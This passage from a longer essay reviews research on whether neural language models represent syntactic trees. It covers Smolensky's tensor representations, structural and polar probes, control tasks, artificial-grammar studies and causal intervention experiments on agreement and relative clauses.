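Smolensky also showed that a network can operate on whole phrases. A single fixed set of weights converts the vector for any two-branched tree into the vector for its right branch. Applied to (dogs (chase cats)), it gives the vector for (chase cats), and it does the same for any other sentence with a verb phrase in that place. This operation depends on form, as the Classical machine's rule does. One can argue that such a network is just another way of building a Classical machine, a possibility Fodor and Pylyshyn had always allowed. The network represents the phrases either way, so this objection doesn't affect the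 question about syntax.

Exact recovery requires each position vector to have at least as many numbers as there are positions in use. A tree with up to five levels of branching has 63 possible positions, so with 50-number embeddings the full representation takes 3,150 numbers. With fewer numbers, the position vectors overlap, and looking up "dogs" also brings back a little of "cats". Smolensky counts this as an advantage because performance declines gradually as structures grow, whereas a memory with a fixed number of slots runs out of room. A more awkward problem arises when the same units hold two structures at once, because "dogs bark" plus "cats purr" gives the same total as "dogs purr" plus "cats bark".

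Smolensky designed these representations by hand. He thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for a network to find its own representations of linguistic structure.

### A map from vectors to trees

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) studied BERT and ELMo. ELMo is an LSTM-based network that learned to predict words from the text before them and, separately, from the text after them. Both networks give each word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in, and neither was trained on syntax trees.

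The trees in this study are dependency trees, which link individual words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who ran out. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, although "store" is closer to "was" in the sentence.

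Hewitt and Manning looked for a way to read these tree distances from the word vectors. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's vectors for two words, the probe calculates

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here B is a table of weights that maps the vectors into a new space, and the bars with the small 2 mean squared length. Training adjusts only B and leaves the network unchanged. It minimises the average gap between d(i, j) and the number of links between the two words in the sentence's tree, over all pairs of words within each sentence of a hand-annotated collection. The same B is used for every sentence.

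The squared length suits trees because it can equal the number of links between any two words. If the main verb is at the origin and each link is a one-unit step in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then two words four links apart differ by one unit in each of four directions. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between them is 4. Ordinary distance can't match the number of links even for a verb with three dependents, because the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible for three separate points.

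To turn the distances back into a tree, the researchers connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many links matched the hand-drawn tree, ignoring direction:

| Source of the distances | Correct links | Correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
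| Averages of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| ELMo's design with random, untrained weights | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The most informative comparison is between the trained and untrained versions of ELMo. Both mix information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, and the probe was trained the same way on both, so the 17-point gain comes from what ELMo learned by predicting words. The first row shows what to expect from a lookup table that ignores context, like the 2011 one.

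A second probe estimated how deep each word is in the tree, which also gives the direction of the links. It identified the top word of the sentence 90% of the time in BERT-large, compared with 64% in the untrained network. The trees also needed few dimensions, as accuracy barely fell when the new space was reduced to 64 or 128 dimensions, from about 1,000 in the original vectors.

Hewitt also tried sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. BERT's vectors for the subject and verb stayed close together in the probe's space, even when he made the verb wrongly plural. The network was therefore not simply matching the verb to a noun of the same number. He offered this as an illustration rather than a full test. The probe's trees also contained mistakes, such as a link from "the" to the verb.

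### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a good score may reflect the probe's own learning rather than the network's. If the vectors preserve the identity and order of the words, a powerful enough probe could learn to parse from those alone.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured part of this problem by training probes on meaningless tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments, so a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the random one.

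| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Random task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer was better at memorising random links than at finding real ones, so its score of 92.3 is poor evidence that ELMo represents syntax. The simpler probes scored nearly as well on the real tasks and were less able to memorise. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, often failed to make the more complex probes selective, and making their hidden layers very small worked better.

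High selectivity doesn't prove that the network represents syntax, because the random task tests only whether a probe can memorise facts about individual words. A probe with high selectivity might still work out the tree from word classes and positions. The untrained network in Hewitt and Manning's experiment partly controls for this, because it also provides information about words and their order.

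The structural probe is deliberately weak and tests a specific hypothesis. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared it with a simple parser with the same number of adjustable weights. The parser found 11.1 percentage points more of the correct links in English, while the probe's distances correlated better with the true ones. The networks' vectors therefore contain more usable information about links than the structural probe extracts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the parser's success comes from the network and how much from the parser's own training.

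Another worry is that probes rely on which words usually go together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, cite a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell that tested probes on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar of English but use invented words. The probes performed well on ordinary sentences but not on these.

### Probing larger models

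Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for the conditions under which probes fail. They trained structural probes and newer polar probes on the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two 7-billion-parameter models that predict the next word, and on a layer of BERT-large. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced the polar probe because distances alone don't give the type of a link, such as subject or object. The polar probe reads the type from the angle between two words. The researchers trained the probes on annotated web text, then tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences of known structure.

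The probes worked much better than the models' raw vectors on ordinary text, but they tended to link words that were close together:

- In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words between the subject and the verb were enough to lower accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points.
- In web text, accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. For links ten levels down, the probes did no better than the raw vectors.
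- In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes found the innermost link, between "fox" and "protects", more often than the outer ones. It is the deepest of the three, but its words are adjacent.

Even with one prepositional phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides of a given word, gave somewhat better results. The second noun misled the probe more when it had the same grammatical number as the subject, whereas the models themselves are more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the numbers differ.

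It is hard to know whether the fault lies with the probe or the models. Large models usually choose the right verb after "the keys to the cabinet", so they must have some way of finding the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the probe's training text join adjacent words, which could bias the probe. The models might also store trees in a form that a linear map distorts, or store them imperfectly. The predictability of the words barely affected the probes' accuracy, which counts in favour of real syntax. If the probes had relied mainly on familiar combinations, surprising words should have lowered their accuracy more.

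In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models that represent syntax trees most clearly are also the best at grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 openly available transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP. No probe's accuracy significantly predicted the overall scores, and the best predictor explained only about 5% of the variation between models. Probe accuracy did not significantly predict scores on subject–verb agreement either.

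Two of the probes did predict scores on pronoun agreement ("herself" and "himself"). But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in a fixed table of embeddings, a task unrelated to the tree. The control probe correlated strongly with scores on irregular verb forms. With so many comparisons, an isolated correlation is weak evidence about syntax.

They then checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, in individual sentences from some of the hardest BLiMP tests. The probe's answer on the link and the model's answer on the sentence pair were either both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time.

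This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a model's grammar with a probe, but it is weaker evidence that the models don't use syntactic trees. Many of the models had similar BLiMP scores, which leaves little variation to predict, and a probe that misses links between distant words will often fail on sentences that the model handles correctly.

Other recent work uses the structural probe to study syntax in more detail. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces the trees across BERT's layers and reports that small units such as subject noun phrases form in lower layers than the links around the main verb. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained probes on standard dependency trees, then used them to measure the distance between chosen pairs of words in different types of clause. In 13 large models, the distances varied with clause type,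 a distinction that comes from a more detailed linguistic theory than the one behind the training trees.

### Grammars with known trees

Linguists disagree about the correct trees for English, and English text contains many clues besides syntax. Artificial grammars avoid both problems because the researcher writes the rules.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on text from context-free grammars with several levels of nested phrases. The strings were hundreds of symbols long but used only a few different symbols, so a short stretch could belong to many kinds of phrase, and working out the structure required comparing possible analyses of the whole string. Trained only to predict the next symbol, the networks learned to continue such strings correctly. Probes could recover from their internal vectors where phrases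 ended and what kind they were, and the attention patterns resembled the steps of a standard parsing algorithm that builds large phrases out of smaller ones it has already found.

Networks like BERT, trained on the same grammars to fill in hidden symbols, were worse at representing the deeper levels. Neighbouring symbols on both sides are often enough to identify a missing one, so this objective does less to make a network learn the large phrases. The 2011 ranking criterion could have the same weakness, since it also tests a word against its neighbours on both sides.

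Haoyu Zhao and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about hidden words in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023). They used a probabilistic context-free grammar, in which every rule has a probability, with rules taken from annotated English newspaper text. For such a grammar, the ideal guess for a hidden word at position i follows from

p(w | the other words) ∝ Σ (over A) outside(A, i) × p(A → w)

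Here A is a word class such as "plural noun", and p(A → w) is the probability that this class produces the word w. The outside term is the total probability of all trees that fit the other words and have class A at position i. The inside–outside algorithm calculates this term by working through the possible phrases from small to large and then back. A network that predicts hidden words perfectly must therefore give the same answers as this algorithm.

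Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer of moderate size can approximately carry out the algorithm. They then trained networks on text from the grammar and found that probes could recover approximate trees and the probabilities that the algorithm assigns to possible phrases.

The formula also applies to logistic ranking of whole sentences, because the ideal scores contain the same word probabilities. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a trained network's scores may be far from ideal.

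### Changing the representation

Probes show that information is present, but a network may carry information that it never uses. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly counted a system with structured symbols as Classical only if the structure of those symbols causes its behaviour. To test for causes, researchers change something inside a network and see whether its output changes as the grammar predicts. Ahuja and colleagues ran this kind of test when they found that one selection of attention heads followed the hierarchical rule and another followed the linear one.

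Yair Lakretz and colleagues examined single units in an LSTM language model in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). When the subject and verb were far apart, the model relied mainly on two units to store whether the subject was singular or plural. Switching off one of these units made verb agreement less accurate for subjects of the corresponding number, particularly when a noun of the other number came before the verb. Other units tracked the sentence's structure and partly controlled when the two number units stored or released their information, so the model had learned more than a count of recent nouns.

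Relative clauses allow a more direct test of phrase boundaries. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the main verb has to agree with "skater", and a network that misplaced the end of the clause might match it to "officers". Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues tested BERT on such sentences in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021). The method has three steps:

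1. Train simple classifiers to find the directions in BERT's vectors that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one.
2. Hide the main verb and shift its vector along those directions, so that it looks as if it were inside the clause, or more clearly outside it. Leave everything else in the vector as it was.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs.

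Shifting BERT's representation of the verb to place it inside the relative clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form, and the opposite shift lowered it. Directions found with one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on other types. BERT therefore uses something like a general category of relative clause when it chooses a verb, which a probe alone could not have shown.

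In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues (2021) changed the activity of individual neurons in GPT-2 and other transformers. They found two distinct mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, and which one a model used depended on the structure of the sentence. The models relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures.

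More recent studies look for shared mechanisms behind different constructions. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald (2025) studied questions, relative clauses and other sentences that connect a phrase such as "what" with a later gap. They inserted part of a model's internal state from one sentence into another, then checked whether the model's predictions about the gap changed accordingly. Parts of the state that controlled these predictions in one construction often did so in others, as most linguistic theories predict. However, the transfer also depended on the constructions' frequency and the type of phrase that had moved, so the mechanism isn't purely structural.

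Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024, which describe such mechanisms in terms of smaller parts. The method breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, and removes features to find which ones affect a given choice. For agreement across a relative clause, the important features included some that respond to the subject's number.

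Interventions can mislead too, because a shifted vector may be one that the network never produces on real text. The network's reaction to such a vector is weak evidence of how it normally works. Most of these experiments also test a single decision, such as the form of a verb. They show that networks use the subject's number and clause boundaries, but not that they build and use a complete tree for every sentence.

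The networks in the probing and intervention studies described here were trained mainly to predict words. ELMo, GPT-2, Mistral, Llama and the LSTM predicted the next word, ELMo also predicted the previous one, and BERT predicted hidden words. For networks trained to detect replaced words, the closest evidence is ELECTRA's high rank on Holmes, a benchmark of probes. To compare the objectives, researchers could train the same structural probe on ELECTRA and on a BERT model of the same size trained on the same text, then repeat the relative-clause intervention on both.

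The structural probe can't be used on the 2011 ranking model, because the model has no separate vector for each word in context. A simpler probe could test for information in the hidden layer about whether the subject is singular or plural, and changing that information would show whether the score depends on it.
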